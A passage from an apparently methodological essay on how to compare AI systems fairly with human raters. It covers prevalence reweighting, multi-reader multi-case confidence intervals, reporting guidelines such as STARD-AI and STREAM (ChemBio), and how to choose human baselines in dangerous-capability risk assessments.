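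The calculation works only for items with a correct answer. Duplicates and questions with no right answer don't belong in e, though the report should still give their number.

### What these corrections can't repair

Reweighting assumes that people would do equally well on each kind of item regardless of the mix. But breast screening and fingerprint studies found that people answer differently when positives are rare, so the reweighted score may not match how people would perform. Researchers have to test people at a realistic prevalence to find out.

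Readers also cannot reweight a kind of item that the test left out. A test with no healthy patients, for example, gives no false-alarm rate to reweight. The limits for dropped items have a similar weakness, because they cover only items that someone collected and counted. A researcher who gathered only famous misdiagnoses could truthfully report that e was zero.

Neither correction helps if the reference standard is wrong or the raters lacked their usual tools. Fixing those problems requires rechecking the reference answers or retesting people under better conditions.

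### Chance in the choice of raters and items

The measured gap depends on the choice of raters as well as items, but Oakden-Rayner and Palmer noted that confidence intervals for pooled raters usually leave out the variation between raters.

Multi-reader multi-case analysis covers both. In the simplest design, every rater judges every item, which produces a grid of answers. From this grid, an analyst can estimate three kinds of variation:

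- r, how much raters differ in overall skill
- c, how much the AI's lead over the average rater varies from item to item
- m, the variation left over, as when a generally good rater misses an item that most people get right

With R raters and C items, the variance of the measured gap is roughly r²/R + c²/C + m²/(R × C). The margin of error for a 95% interval is about 1.96 times the square root of that sum.

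Suppose r is 8 points, c is 45 and m is 40. With five raters and 200 items, the sum is 12.8 + 10.1 + 1.6 = 24.5, which gives a margin of about 9.7 points. If the AI led by 8 points, the interval would run from −1.7 to 17.7, so the lead could be due to chance. An analyst who ignored the differences between raters would leave out the first term and get an interval from 1.3 to 14.7, which would make the lead seem real.

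| Raters | Items | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | ±9.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | ±7.3 |
| 20 | 200 | ±7.3 |
| 20 | 2,000 | ±4.0 |

In this example, using four times as many raters narrows the margin as much as using ten times as many items. With only five raters, the margin would stay near 7 points no matter how many items they judged. It should be even wider, because five people are too few to estimate reliably how much raters differ.

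An analyst can also find the interval by resampling. A computer draws a new group of raters at random from the original group, allowing repeats, and does the same with the items. It calculates the gap for these raters and items, then repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

Medical researchers often use this kind of study to compare the same doctors with and without AI advice. A weak doctor lowers both scores, so the effect largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. When the AI works alone, the differences between doctors don't cancel out, so the study may need more doctors.

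Whether to account for differences between raters depends on the claim. A researcher who says that an AI beats radiologists in general must account for them. The newspaper tested 12 of its 15 editors and wants to know only about its own staff, so it can largely ignore those differences.

### What existing guidelines ask for

Guidelines already cover most of the minimum report, but no single one covers all of it. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people for *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, a checklist that adds or changes 18 items in an older one for diagnostic tests.

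STARD-AI covers the choice of test items well. It asks researchers to list exclusions in the order they applied them, draw a diagram of how many patients remained at each stage, and say whether they fixed the AI's threshold in advance. It also asks them to report how severe the disease was, what the patients without it had instead, and whether the test data match the patients doctors would use the AI on. But no item covers how many human readers the AI was compared with, how the researchers recruited them, or how much time they had.

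A checklist also works only if researchers complete it. One team left the lines on intended sample size, registration and study protocol blank in its copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives advice on reader studies of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. These studies test whether the software helps readers, not whether it outperforms them. US rules require makers of some of this software to describe their testing methods and data in advance, to show that the software improves readers' performance, and to include enough cases from important patient groups to give a confidence interval for each group.

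The FDA warns that a laboratory can't easily reproduce a clinic, and recommends that companies submit study plans for review before they begin. According to DiMe, a digital medicine society, the guidance accepts enriched test sets if they are carefully designed and reflect the intended patients. But the guidance concerns radiologists who use the software, so a company can follow all of it and still have no evidence on whether the software alone is better than radiologists.

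Cowley and colleagues, who concentrate on the human side, advise researchers to give people and AI matching items, try the test out first, pay people fairly, check that they are attentive and report how much they differ from one another. They also advise against recruiting participants from the research team. That warning is needed because, in the review by Mei and colleagues, 13% of the papers that described their raters had used their own authors.

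Cowley and colleagues suggest removing items that may be too difficult or frustrating for people, because participants might give up and answer carelessly. The concern is reasonable, but this could remove the items on which the AI has its largest lead. Shorter sessions would be a better solution. If researchers do drop the items, they should report how many they dropped and the AI's score on them.

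In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that a person or machine may fail a test because they lack the ability, or only because something superficial in the test keeps them from showing it. The low human score on V* may be an example of the second, if people could have answered correctly with a larger picture.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, covers most of what STARD-AI omits. It calls for the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the developer recruited and motivated them, their time and tools, and any difference between their test and the AI's. Developers must repeat these details in their own reports even if someone else measured the human baseline. A researcher who followed both guidelines would produce nearly all of the minimum report. The main additions would be the human and AI results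 by item difficulty and the AI's score on the dropped items.

### What a risk assessment needs as well

When a developer uses a comparison to decide whether a model is dangerous, the threat should determine who takes part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe who might misuse the model, how they might do it and which of the model's abilities would help them. Its sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a dangerous biological agent. For this threat, the most direct test compares novices with the model to novices with only ordinary internet search.

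Comparisons with specialists are still useful, because each one supports a different conclusion:

| The model does better than | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Novices with internet search | Help people with little training |
| A typical specialist | Replace an adviser that novices couldn't find |
| A team of specialists | Help even a well-staffed group |

If a developer reports only one of these, readers have to guess the others. Reporting the range also makes it harder for the developer to choose the human baseline that gives the most convenient answer.

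The developer also needs a rule for acting on uncertain results. Suppose specialists average 50% on a test, with a confidence interval from 42% to 58%, and a model scores 46%, with an interval from 43% to 49%. The developer would release the model if it compared only the averages, but not if it restricted every model whose upper limit reaches the specialists' lower limit. The stricter rule makes sense if releasing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a harmless one. It also gives the developer a reason to test more specialists, since a narrower interval would lead to fewer needless restrictions.

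The developer should decide how to interpret the scores before seeing them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for a report to state which scores would be strong evidence that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose those scores in advance. Some tests can give strong evidence of only one or the other. In the paper's sample text, science undergraduates score 60% on a fairly easy multiple-choice test. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score shows only that the model needs further testing.

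Sometimes a developer can't measure human performance because the test would be illegal, unsafe or too expensive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* then asks for an explanation and another point of comparison, such as a panel of biosecurity experts who agree on what score would worry them. Developers of weaker models can compare their models with the leading ones. But if each new model only has to look no worse than the best existing model, the accepted level of danger can rise gradually without anyone deciding that it should.

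### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of experts

Researchers can publish most of the minimum report now, because they already know how many items they dropped, how many were positive, where the answers came from and how long the raters had. The most useful addition would be a file with every rater's and every AI system's answer to every item, without the raters' names. Anyone could then reweight the results, calculate an interval that covers both raters and items, or check whether one weak rater had lowered the average. Running the AI on the dropped items should come next, since it usually costs little.

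Expert raters are far more expensive. The sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes 15 specialists paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours each, or up to $24,000 before bonuses. A large AI company can afford that, but a university team may not be able to. A team with less money can still make a sound claim about a smaller group, such as the staff of one clinic.

Some fields have too few specialists, whatever the budget. Researchers can ask each one to judge only part of the test, as six of the studies reviewed by Zhao and colleagues did. Developers can also share one carefully measured baseline, along with each expert's answers, so anyone who drops some questions can recalculate the human score.

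Developers have good reason to keep hazardous questions secret, since a published question or answer could help someone build a weapon. But this rarely justifies hiding the number of questions, the reasons for dropping some, the experts' qualifications, or how long they worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends publishing an example with the dangerous parts removed. The developer can show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers have to trust the body, so it should state exactly what it checked.

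A human score at a realistic prevalence is the hardest thing to provide, because raters may have to judge thousands of items to see enough positives. Researchers can avoid much of this extra judging by mixing test cases into people's normal work, as one hospital did with 100 mammograms over nine months. This requires an employer's cooperation and a way to prevent harm to real patients or customers, so few teams will be able to start with this method.
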